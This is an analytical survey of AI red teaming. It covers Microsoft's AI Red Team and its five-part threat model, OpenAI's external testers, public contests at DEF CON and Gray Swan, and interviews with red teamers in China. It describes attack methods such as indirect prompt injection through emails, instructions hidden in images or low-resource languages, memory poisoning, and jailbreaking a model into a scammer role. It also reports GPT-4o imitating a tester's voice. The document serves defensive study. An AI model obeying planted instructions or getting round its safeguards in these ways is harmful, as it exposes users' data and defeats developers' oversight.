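The most sophisticated automation in these reports targeted conventional security products. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents repeatedly tested its malware against security software and altered it until the software no longer detected it. This method doesn't require gradients, only a way to tell whether each attempt has failed. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* assumes that an attacker without gradients would do something similar, making random changes and keeping the best.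 The same trial and error can work on prompts, and a developer can train a model to do it, as with GPT-Red.

### Why the record is lopsided

Recorded attacks strongly suggest that breaking an AI system does not require mathematics. Phishers, chatbot users and a state-sponsored espionage group all succeeded without any visible use of it, and Microsoft's red team has had similar experiences with simple attacks. But these sources are poor evidence of whether sophisticated attacks are rare.

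Crude attacks are easier to catch. Anthropic identified its 832 accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators, so anyone who got past both is missing from the data. Companies also see only what happens on their own services. An attacker who runs an open model on private hardware has full access to the model's gradients and does not appear in any company's logs.

Publication biases the record in the other direction, toward unusual cases. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. If even these begin with a cover story, that is some evidence that cover stories are enough. But Anthropic may have chosen a case for its victims or for how much work the AI did, even if the jailbreak was ordinary.

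Lists of supposedly real attacks have a similar problem. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed well-known cases, mostly from a public collection kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some of them, academics had attacked a real product or simulated an attack without meaning any harm. Counting these cases as crimes would make criminals look more like researchers than they are.

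Attackers also have little reason to develop a better method while a simple one works. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said in 2022 that the expensive part was building a tool that could produce many varied attacks without an obvious signature, not computing an adversarial example. The Russian group's agents were already doing some of that work by 2026. If developers get better at recognising cover stories while automation keeps getting cheaper, the attacks of the next few years may be quite different from those on record. The evidence supports starting a red team's work with simple attacks, but testing only those assumes that adversaries won't change.

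## Microsoft's AI Red Team and its first hundred products

Records of real attacks show only what adversaries have already tried. A company can also attack its own products to find weaknesses before adversaries do, and Microsoft has had a team for this since 2018. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work on the team, described what they had learned from red teaming their first hundred generative AI products. They test whole products as well as bare models, so their account is directly relevant to the belief that red teaming means attacking the model.

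### From software flaws to harmful content

At first, the team looked for ordinary security flaws and tried to fool older kinds of machine-learning models, and in 2021 it still worked mainly on application security. After ChatGPT came out, Microsoft began building language models into its products as assistants called copilots, starting with Bing Chat in February 2023. The team then devoted a larger share of its operations to finding harmful content, but it kept testing for security failures such as leaked data and stolen passwords.

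By October 2024, the team had run more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. Apps and features made up 45 per cent of the products, models 24 per cent, plugins 16 per cent and copilots 15 per cent, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. About three quarters were therefore systems containing a model rather than models alone. Microsoft sells a lot of software, so a company that only trains models would have a different mix.

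The red team finds failures, and the people who build the product repair them with resources from Microsoft. Microsoft calls red teaming the first step in identifying potential harms, and has other programmes to measure and manage the risks afterwards. The attackers therefore never have to judge their own repairs, but a finding is worth little if the product team ignores it, which is the danger the Defense Science Board warned about in 2003. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many of their findings led to a fix.

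### The five parts of the threat model

The team records failures as different as a leaked password and a sexist picture. To let colleagues compare them, it describes each one using the same five parts: the system, the actor, the actor's methods, the weakness and the impact.

The system is the product under test, here the whole assistant. The actor is the person the team imitates, such as the scammer with the hidden instructions or a user who just wants a summary.

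The team describes the actor's methods at three levels of detail. A tactic is a stage of the attack, such as scouting the system or getting past its defences. A technique is a way of completing that stage, and the scammer's technique is indirect prompt injection. The procedure is the exact steps that reproduce the failure. Where it can, the team labels tactics and techniques with terms from two public catalogues that MITRE maintains. ATT&CK covers conventional attacks on computers, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI.

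The weakness is what makes the attack possible, in this case the model's difficulty distinguishing instructions from the text of an email. The impact is the resulting harm, such as the theft of the user's data.

Separating the weakness from the impact is useful because an attack can exploit several weaknesses, and one weakness may need several repairs. The assistant's developer could remove suspicious text from emails before the model reads them, and train the model to prioritize some instructions over others. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect such measures to reduce the risk but not eliminate it. They advise developers to assume that a model that reads untrusted text may produce any output and reveal any private information it has been given. On that assumption, the safest repair is often to limit what the assistant can see and do.

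### Planning an operation backwards

The team starts its planning with the impact, even though impact comes last in the threat model. It asks what harm the product could do in the real world, then works out how somebody could cause that harm.

If the harm is that a stranger reads the user's private mail, the team can test whether the stranger could do so by stealing a login, exploiting a badly set permission or hiding instructions in a message. A team that started from a list of known jailbreaks might get the assistant to write rude summaries without checking the permissions.

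The team narrows down which attacks to test by considering what the model can do. For example, larger models can often read text in unusual encodings, so an attacker may be able to hide instructions there. A small model may not understand the encoding, in which case testing it for this attack would waste time. Larger models also tend to know more about subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons.

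While testing Phi-3, a family of Microsoft models, the team found that the larger versions were generally better at following users' instructions. This made them more useful, but Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that it may also make them easier to jailbreak. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team, writes in a column for SC Media that smaller models are typically safer, but this is true only of some risks. A weak model can do serious harm without an attacker, for example by leaving an allergy out of a patient's summary.

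Planning from harm misses harms that nobody has imagined, so the team tries to imagine new ones when models gain new abilities. When the latest models seemed more persuasive than earlier chatbots, the team tested whether a scammer could use one to automate fraud. The testers jailbroke a model so that it would accept the role of scammer, gave it information about persuasion, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could hold a spoken conversation. The test showed that somebody could build such a system from readily available parts, but it didn't measure how many people would fall for the scam.

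### An outdated video component

One product used generative AI to process videos. The team checked it for conventional security flaws and found that it relied on an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program.

The old version of FFmpeg had a well-known type of flaw called server-side request forgery. An attacker who uploaded a specially made video file could make the service send requests to machines on its internal network, which outsiders can't normally reach. The replies could reveal details of those machines and help the attacker gain more control over the system. The developers fixed this by installing a secure version and isolating it from the network.

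The flaw was in an outdated component, not the AI model, so no prompt would have exposed it. A penetration tester who knew nothing about language models could have found it by scanning the online service, recognising the outdated component and working out what an intruder might do with it. A product team that bought a thoroughly tested model and did no further testing would still have had the problem.

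Other cases suggest that this one wasn't isolated. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite outside researchers who reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. Encryption hid the words but not the length of each token, and the researchers could infer much of the text from those lengths. The leak came from how the services transmitted replies, so retraining the model wouldn't have fixed it.

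Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes another flaw that outsiders discovered. An attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the log customers rely on to see who has accessed what. Microsoft searched more than 90 million records from a separate logging system, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it.

Siva Kumar writes that "traditional security exploits still rule". The cases show that ordinary software flaws can be serious in AI products, but not that they are more common or more damaging than model failures. Microsoft would have to publish its findings by type and severity to show that, and the hundred-product paper contains no such count.

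### A chatbot and a user in distress

A flaw like the one in FFmpeg is usually easy to reproduce and explain, and security staff broadly agree on how serious it is. But when a model gives a reply that seems harmful, testers may not know how often it will recur or why the model produced it, and they may disagree about whether it is harmful.

The team ran into this difficulty when it tested how chatbots respond to people in distress. Its testers held long conversations in which they played users who wouldn't be trying to make the chatbot fail: someone who had lost a loved one, someone who wanted mental health advice, and someone who intended to harm themselves.

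Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same harmful content is probably more serious when it reaches an ordinary user than when someone has deliberately provoked it. A person who sets out to jailbreak a model at least knows what they are asking for.

The testers needed clinical advice to judge the replies, because a response can be polite and free of forbidden words but still leave a vulnerable person worse off. The team began writing guidelines with Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe the situations to test, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and rank the possible effects on the user by severity. They were unfinished when the paper came out.

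The team uses language models as scorers for simpler tasks, such as spotting hate speech or explicit sexual content. It found them less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where it has relied on subject-matter experts in several operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues go further and claim that only people can assess the full range of interactions that users might have with AI. They give good reasons, but they didn't test the claim by comparing human judgements with a scorer's. Human review also means that people have to read disturbing replies.

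The threat model fits this case awkwardly because its vocabulary comes from computer security. The paper classifies the distressed user's conversation as "defense evasion", a label for getting past a system's protections, although a grieving person isn't trying to get past anything. The five parts still help the team describe what happened. The team seems aware of the poor fit, since it warns that individual frameworks are often too restrictive and invites other teams to use only the parts that suit them.

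Microsoft has since used clinical expertise on a much larger scale. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries helped evaluate Copilot Health, a service that answers questions about users' symptoms and medical records, before its release in May 2026. Clinicians also helped design the automated tests. The product's own team organised this work, which suggests that a central red team doesn't need to employ every kind of expert.

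### Fifty images per prompt

In another operation, the team tested an image generator for gender bias. The testers wrote prompts about people in everyday situations without giving anyone's gender. One prompt described a standing secretary talking to a seated boss in a conference room. The testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the pictures by hand.

The team needed so many images because a single picture of a male boss and a female secretary doesn't prove bias. The generator has to depict each person somehow, and that combination exists in plenty of real offices. Bias becomes visible only if the same combination appears far too often, so the team had to estimate how often it appeared.

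Fifty images give only a rough estimate. If a share *p* of the bosses in *n* images are men, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is approximately:

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a sample of 50 images has equal numbers of men and women, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Fifty images are enough to detect a generator that nearly always draws a man, but not one that draws one 55 per cent of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues show four of the images and give no totals, so readers can't tell how biased the generator was.

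This operation required patience and consistent labelling, but no hacking skill. Consistent labelling is hard when a figure's gender is unclear. Somebody also had to decide what a fair result would be. One company might want equal numbers of male and female bosses, while another might want the pictures to match the actual workforce, so the same 50 images could pass one standard and fail the other.

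Bias can also get less attention than more urgent harms. When Microsoft developed its image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, it concentrated on violence, nudity and risks to children. Reviewers manually examined more than 2,000 images from the second model. However, Microsoft separately expanded its internal benchmarks to test how fairly its models represent people.

### Are simple methods as good as gradients?

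Bullwinkel and colleagues say that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. In one of their examples, a model that accepts both images and text usually refused to help with illegal activities when testers typed the request, but often complied when they put the instructions inside an image.

Microsoft's AI Red Team also argues that attackers do better when they target the whole system. In one operation, the testers used prompt injections in a language with relatively little training data to find out which internal functions a product had. They then used an indirect injection to make the product write a script that ran those functions and gave them private user data. They wrote all the injections by hand.

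An attacker who computes gradients needs to know which output to aim for, and much of the testers' work in this operation was finding that out. Computing gradients might have improved one of the injections, but the testers would still have had to understand how the parts of the product fitted together. That need is a stronger argument for simple methods than the fact that a jailbreak sometimes works.

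Security teams can't make an attack impossible, so they mostly try to make it cost more than it is worth. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Safety training can make such prompts harder to find but can't guarantee that none exist. As long as jailbreaks are cheap, most attackers have no reason to pay for more elaborate attacks.

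But none of this shows that simple methods do "just as well", because the paper reports no test of both kinds of attack on the same products. It gives no success rates, no count of the simple attacks that failed, and no figure for how often the team tried gradient-based ones. The team also chose which five case studies to publish.

The secrecy of commercial models does not always rule out gradient-based attacks. Microsoft's own staff can have access to the internal details of the models it trains, and anyone can download an open model. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, the gradient-based method GCG did well against some small open models, so a developer who releases a model openly has good reason to test it both with and without gradients.

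Success rates might not have settled the question anyway. A Microsoft Research group has found what Microsoft calls "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in evaluations that use one AI system to judge another.

Microsoft is also reporting on its own work, and it benefits if customers believe that its testing is thorough. It doesn't name the video service, the image generator or the model that followed instructions written in images, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* acknowledges that companies may be using red teaming effectively in private, and objects mainly to treating it as a solution to every risk.

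Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete" and recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used with Phi-3. This makes it hard to believe that a red-team exercise certifies a product as safe. Because the admission is awkward for a company that sells AI, it is more credible than a boast would be.

Microsoft's tests of a hundred products show how attackers can combine weaknesses across a system, which adds to the evidence from phishing pages and chat logs. A developer can't learn from these tests how much less a gradient-based attack would have found.

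### More operations, agents and outside specialists

The team has become much busier since the paper. It carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to the technology news site DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025. These figures don't show how long an operation took or how many people worked on it.

Most of Microsoft's AI releases probably never get their own red-team operation. The company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. When the team first counted a hundred products, it had tested about five for every four operations. If that ratio still held, 100 operations a year would cover roughly one release in twenty. The team concentrates on new technologies and high-impact uses, so it presumably tests a larger share of the risky releases. The other products depend on their own teams' assessments and on the company's standard tests.

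Some of the team's new work is on agents. The team has studied memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an assistant's memory that can affect its later behaviour. It also helped identify the main risks of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage a user's calendar. These included jailbreaks, indirect prompt injection, harmful content and mistakes in carrying out tasks.

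Cowork resembles the email assistant in the threat model, except that it can act on what it reads. It has only its user's access, and it warns the user about suspected injections. It also asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. That exception makes the agent more convenient but removes a check when a malicious email might misdirect it. Microsoft reports that Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" in tests by the product's developers, but gives no figures.

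In May 2026, Microsoft also released RAMPART, a free tool that lets developers turn a red team's findings into tests they can rerun whenever they change an agent. Unlike a list of failures, the tests can show when an update brings back a problem that developers had already fixed.

Microsoft increasingly gets help from outside. Over the year covered by its 2026 report, it worked with ten firms that specialise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes with expertise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In May 2026 it agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute test its most advanced models. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* quotes Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, as saying these bodies have national security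 expertise that Microsoft lacks.

On 27 July 2026, Microsoft launched the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) with a post by Siva Kumar, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. According to the post, Microsoft has funded 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join red-team operations when its own staff lack the necessary knowledge.

Siva Kumar argues that no single internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and professional expertise that the work now requires. The team's earlier test of Phi-3.5 illustrates the problem. The model's refusals held up surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, although Microsoft had done the later stages of training only in English. But all four languages have plenty of text online, and Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't know whether the result would hold for languages with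 less. Translating the prompts wouldn't be enough to find out, because what counts as harmful also varies between cultures.

The university gifts won't fill that gap directly. They come without conditions, so the labs can study whatever they like, including problems unwelcome to Microsoft. The gifts may also be modest. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, which would pay for only a small part of a research group's work. The specialist network could do more to change who attacks Microsoft's products, but the company was still building it when it announced the alliance.

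## Outside testers: OpenAI's expert network and the public exercise at DEF CON

OpenAI has invited outsiders to attack its models since early 2022, when it was preparing to release the image generator DALL·E 2, while Microsoft began building its network of outside specialists only in 2026. OpenAI chooses its testers largely for their expertise. By contrast, the organisers of a public exercise at DEF CON in August 2023 let in students, hackers and anybody else willing to queue.

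### Choosing the testers and what they see

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls each round of testing a campaign. A campaign starts with a threat model, which here means a list of guesses about who might use the AI model to harm whom, and how. OpenAI's staff make the first guesses because they have seen early test results and know which abilities are new. Outsiders can then narrow the list or add to it.

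OpenAI chooses whom to invite based on the risks it expects from each model. For GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk that the model would act on its own or seek power. For DALL·E 3, a later image generator, it worried more about misleading and biased pictures, so it needed people with different experience. Scientists helped test o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on protocols for biological experiments. Someone without laboratory training could confirm that o1 had written a protocol but probably could not tell whether it would work.

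OpenAI then decides which version of the model the testers get, and when. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model can do while the findings can still influence the rest of its training. But this version is harder to use, so testers may underestimate the finished model, and some of the failures they report will disappear once OpenAI adds the safeguards. The released product has all of its protections, including the monitoring of accounts, but by then the public has it too. Testers can also get versions with some or most of the planned safeguards.

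The interface affects what people test. A tester with access to a programming interface can send prompts from a script. A chat window like ChatGPT's encourages people to explore and shows them what a customer would see. OpenAI has also used tools that display several replies side by side, with set questions for testers to answer about them. These tools produce tidier data but push testers toward particular tasks.

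Testers usually record the prompt, the reply, the type of risk, and how serious they think it is and why. The hobbyists of 2022 rarely kept notes like these.

### How much the instructions matter

OpenAI gives testers open-ended instructions when they are looking for new risks. In more structured campaigns, it tells them which areas to test, which attackers to imagine and how to present their findings.

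Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how much such choices change the results. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single line to several hundred words. For their experiment, they took five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and Gray Swan (which runs public contests in attacking AI) had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. An attacker model then used each version to write 100 attacks, refined them with PAIR and tried them on five open models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

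The vaguest and the most specific descriptions of a harm both led to more successful attacks than those in the middle. Instructions with examples also did better, while instructions that defined the harm did worse. Short and long instructions beat medium ones, but this result is hard to interpret because the five original texts differed in many ways besides length.

The attackers were all language models, so the experiment can't show that a biologist or a lawyer would respond the same way. It does suggest that if two campaigns test the same model with different instructions, a difference in their results may have nothing to do with the model. Feffer and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the instructions along with the findings.

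### A model that copied its tester's voice

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, can hold a spoken conversation. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's published account of the model's tests and safeguards, more than 100 outsiders tested it. They spoke 45 languages between them and came from 29 countries.

The testers had access to successive versions of the model from early March to late June. Ten people first tested unfinished versions in single-turn conversations. Thirty then tested a version with early safeguards, 65 tested later versions, and 65 tested near-final versions in the iPhone app. These figures add up to 170, so some people probably took part in more than one phase.

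In rare cases, the model imitated the person it was talking to. In one recording, it bursts out with "No!" and continues in a voice like the red teamer's. The imitation was unintended, so it wasn't a jailbreak. A test that looked only at transcripts would have missed it, since the words could be harmless and transcripts don't record the voice.

OpenAI then had to decide what kind of problem this was. A copied voice could help a fraudster, and it was also a defect, because the assistant is supposed to keep its preset voice. Ahmad and colleagues describe such decisions as a main challenge after any campaign. Staff check whether an existing policy covers an example and whether the output violates that policy. If no policy applies, they may have to write one or change how they want the model to behave.

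To fix the fault, the company trained the model on examples spoken in approved voices, which it had created with voice actors. It also added a separate classifier that checks the voice as the model speaks and blocks the output if the voice doesn't match.

OpenAI also turned the finding into a test that staff can rerun on a new version of the model without assembling 100 people again. The classifier caught every meaningful change of voice in the test, in English and in other languages. About 4 per cent of its alarms in English conversations were false, and about 5 per cent in other languages. OpenAI designed the test and reported these figures itself, and it still lists unintentional imitation as a weakness of the model.

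OpenAI used a similar method with DALL·E 3. Outside testers had found ways to get sexual images, pictures of self-harm and images likely to mislead people. The company used some of their prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 write more like them, and checked whether the system refused or safely reworded each request. A test built this way can cover many variations of a known failure.

### Costs and limits of expert testing

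Ahmad and colleagues admit that campaigns like these take a lot of time and money, and that smaller organisations may not be able to run them at scale. Testers also have to think like attackers and look at disturbing material, which can harm them psychologically. The paper recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.

Bringing in outsiders creates some of the risks. A tester who learns a new jailbreak could leak it, and criminals could use it before the developer fixes the weakness. Many testers also have research or business interests, so early access can give them an unfair advantage over competitors.

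Findings also go out of date, because OpenAI changes its models after release and a campaign covers only the versions tested. Judging the replies is getting harder too. As models can answer more advanced science questions, fewer people know enough to tell whether an answer is dangerous. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists this as one of three main limits of red teaming.

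### Outside testing in 2026

The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits internal and external jailbreak testing for part of the company's confidence in the model, but does not say how many people took part or how many hours they spent. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, the kind of reuse the 2024 paper recommended.

Several of the outside testers are now organisations. Gray Swan worked with OpenAI to test how well Astra resists prompt injection. Irregular, a security company, ran three sets of hacking challenges. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one set, compared with 34 for its predecessor. These challenges measure how much the model could help an attacker, which is different from searching for ways around its safeguards.

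The UK's AI Security Institute did search for ways around the safeguards when it tested GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Its expert red teamers found one jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The result is strong evidence of a weakness in the safeguards, but OpenAI had supplied the requests and so helped decide what the outsiders would test.

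### Fifty minutes at DEF CON

SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence organised the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON 31 with support from the White House. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called it the first public event of its kind. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part in the DEF CON exercise, including 220 community college students and others whom the organisers brought in from 18 states. Participants shared 156 laptops, and each had 50 minutes to try as many of 21 challenges as possible, according to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. If everyone used one full session, they did about 1,870 hours of testing in total.

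The challenges didn't require specialist knowledge. Participants had to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, make an arithmetic error, invent a mountain range or claim that some groups of people are worth less than others. In another challenge, the model played a company's system administrator, and the participant had to persuade it to grant administrator rights.

Participants who thought an attack had worked submitted the conversation for grading. Independent judges reviewed the accepted submissions and awarded points. Some rules made judging easier, such as a requirement that certain false claims be checkable on Wikipedia. That requirement kept the exercise fair but excluded mistakes that only a lawyer or doctor would recognise.

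The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions. Graders accepted 2,702 of the submissions, or 42.3 per cent, although the slides give 45.39 per cent. The slides also give an average of 3.82 conversations per person, but their totals work out at 7.8. The organisers called these figures initial data, and the totals are probably more reliable than the averages.

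People submitted only the conversations they thought had succeeded, so neither percentage measures how often the models failed. Accepted submissions made up about 15 per cent of all conversations, but even that figure combines easy and hard challenges, attempted by both beginners and experts. The three winners had 58 of their 72 submissions accepted, roughly twice the acceptance rate for all submissions.

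### What the crowd found

Some of the most successful strategies at DEF CON were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Asking for a story or a role play worked well. Speaking with authority about a subject also worked well, because a model might agree with a confident user who was wrong. These findings come from the organisers' 2024 report, whose summary is reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

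This could also happen to people who aren't attacking anything. Someone who believes a false claim about tax law, for example, may explain it to a chatbot and get a reply that builds on it. The organisers point out that people give chatbots more personal detail and opinion than they would type into a search engine. A user can therefore push the model toward the answer they want without meaning to.

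When users wrote hostile messages, the models mostly matched the harmfulness of the messages without increasing it, and in a few cases they calmed the conversation down. Matching a user's tone can still reinforce what that user already believes.

CyberScoop concluded that the event had exposed wide gaps in the safety of models on the market. The data can't show whose gaps were widest, because the published conversations don't identify the developer and the systems weren't equivalent. Some developers had provided research models with little safety training, while others had provided complete systems with extra filters.

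Participants also spread their effort unevenly. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, 12 times as many as a challenge about models that treat majority and minority groups inconsistently. Only 414 conversations, or 2.4 per cent, were attempts to find harmful behaviour that the model showed in other languages but avoided in English. Participants had 50 minutes and hoped to win a prize, which probably made puzzles with a definite answer more appealing.

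### From graphics cards to cash

The three winners at DEF CON 31 each received a graphics card worth about $4,500. At the next year's event, the organisers offered $10,000 in bounties for flaws in OLMo, an open language model. Shea-Blymyer, who won the prize for best submission, explains in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that participants had to find flaws not mentioned in the model card, a document describing what a model is meant to do. A single bad reply was not enough. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 participants prepared 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400.

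*Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, welcomes this attention to process and rigour. A report about how a model departs from its documentation is more useful to a developer than a screenshot of one strange answer. Such reports also take longer to write, which may be why the large number of participants produced so few.

Contests grew much larger once they moved online. Gray Swan (2025) ran one for the UK's AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to do 44 specific harmful things, and about 62,000 succeeded. The participants shared $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack, not counting the cost of running the models.

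The UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind paid for the prizes, and experts from the British and American government institutes judged the contest, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that some of the 22 anonymous models had not yet been released. A public contest can therefore find failures before a launch, which was once an advantage of private campaigns.

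Gray Swan has since held repeated contests in indirect prompt injection, including rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week bounty, sponsored by several AI companies, for attacks on agents as customers use them. These contests are still billed as public, but they increasingly reward specialists. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results of an earlier round, which had 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes.

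### What experts and crowds miss

Experts can judge outputs that a crowd can't, work on a model for weeks, and are easier to trust with dangerous material. But there are few of them, and the developer picks them to investigate risks it already suspects. Open-ended instructions only partly solve the second problem. OpenAI had asked the people who made the voice finding to explore, but it already thought the feature they were exploring might be risky.

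Rumman Chowdhury, who helped to organise the DEF CON challenge, argues in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* that public exercises capture a wider range of perspectives than a typical professional team. The finding about confident users supports her argument, because it concerns the way ordinary people talk. However, short sessions favour quick attacks. The average conversation at DEF CON had 9.4 messages, counting both sides, so it could reveal little about failures that develop over a long exchange.

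Organisers can also choose a crowd for its local knowledge, as IMDA, the Singapore government's media and technology agency, did in two exercises. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes the first, in which people from nine Asia-Pacific countries looked for cultural stereotypes in English and regional languages. They could recognise insults and assumptions that an American tester might miss. In the second, more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries looked for leaks of private data in applications, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).

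Some contests use experts and a crowd for different tasks. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to get past filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants had to get answers to set questions on eight levels, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. They needed skill at jailbreaking but no training in chemistry, because Anthropic had already chosen the questions. This approach works only when the developer already knows which answers are dangerous.

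*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes purposes for public exercises besides finding flaws, such as making people aware of how generative AI can fail and giving weight to their communities' concerns. By that standard, the students who flew to Las Vegas were worth inviting even if they found nothing new. A contest with large cash prizes serves these purposes less well if a few experienced attackers win most of the money.

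### Who controls access and publication

The organisers of the DEF CON challenge object that AI companies mostly do their red teaming in private. The companies that build the models also define what counts as a success and check whether they have achieved it. Outsiders in a private campaign can only partly reduce that control, because OpenAI chooses the testers, the version they see and the first list of risks, and later decides whether a finding breaks its rules.

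OpenAI has reasonable arguments for some of this. An unfinished model may contain trade secrets, and testers could leak a jailbreak or exploit their early access. Even the DEF CON organisers accept that protecting security and intellectual property sometimes requires closed testing.

Companies also had some influence over the DEF CON exercise. The report's authors included people from Cohere and Google, which both had models in the challenge, and all partners, including companies, received the report for review before publication. The authors maintain that their analysis was independent. The 2,244 participants could attack the models but had no say in the report's contents.

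Dziemian and colleagues compromised between publishing and withholding the attacks from Gray Swan's injection contests. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave the full collection to the British and American government institutes. They published the testing software but only 95 of the successful attacks, all of which had worked on an open model but not on any closed one. Releasing everything would have given criminals thousands of tested attacks. The institutes can check the developers' claims, but most independent researchers have to ask for an evaluation.

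The danger of publishing a jailbreak doesn't explain why a developer would withhold how many testers it used, how long they had, which versions they saw or what instructions they received. Ahmad and colleagues list several of these details among those a developer might disclose, and OpenAI published many of them for GPT-4o. Ahmad and colleagues also write that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds", which would mean someone outside the company decides how serious a finding must be before the company has to act.

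## How red teamers fare inside organisations

Most red teamers can't fix the failures they find. They report them to developers or managers, who decide whether to delay a launch, pay for a fix or do nothing. Companies rarely let outsiders observe this process, and even academic projects usually stay confidential until publication, as Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore rely mostly on interviews. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li asked red teamers in China who does the work, how much authority they have and what happens to their findings.

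### Fifteen interviews in China

The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to recommend others. They used two early interviews to improve their questions and based the formal study on the next 15. Six of those 15 interviewees worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent red-teaming firms and two worked on government projects. The online interviews lasted 46 minutes on average. The researchers tagged passages in the transcripts, much as Inie's team had done, and sorted 266 tags into 31 categories.

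Like Inie's interviews, these can show that something happens, but not how often. The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. Five were academics, so the findings about company politics rest on ten people at most. Everyone worked in China, where companies face different rules from those in Europe or the United States. The researchers spoke almost entirely to red teamers, so the managers and developers the red teamers complained about had no chance to reply.

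### Who gets the job and when they start

Ren and colleagues write that red teaming often falls to students, recent graduates and women. Their evidence about junior staff is reasonable. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, which defends the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

One participant, who worked in e-commerce, said her managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. She said they thought women were less likely to quit, and a man who had left the team before she joined had told her that the images affected his sex life. Her account covers only one workplace, and 13 of the 15 participants were men, so the study can't show that women do most of this work elsewhere.

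Red teamers usually joined projects late. Eleven participants said they started after developers had built the software, and the other four said they started just before release. By then, an objection to the basic design may require developers to redo months of work. Ren and colleagues think this explains much of the resistance that red teamers meet, and they recommend involving red teamers throughout development.

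The researchers also describe red teams as consistently small, but their data don't quite support this. They list teams of four to 50 people, though some figures may refer to whole departments, since the participant whose team they list at 50 described a team of four. Participants said blue teams were usually larger, but the researchers give numbers for both sides only for the government project.

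Even a large team may have little freedom to choose what it tests. At a social media company, four people each monitored a bot's comments for a separate list of keywords, and they discussed only those keywords. An expert in crisis management, invited to test a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot produce them. Someone with that background could presumably have looked for more dangerous failures.

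The e-commerce engineer said her employer aimed to be the "second least" compliant company in its industry because it assumed that regulators would punish only the worst offenders.

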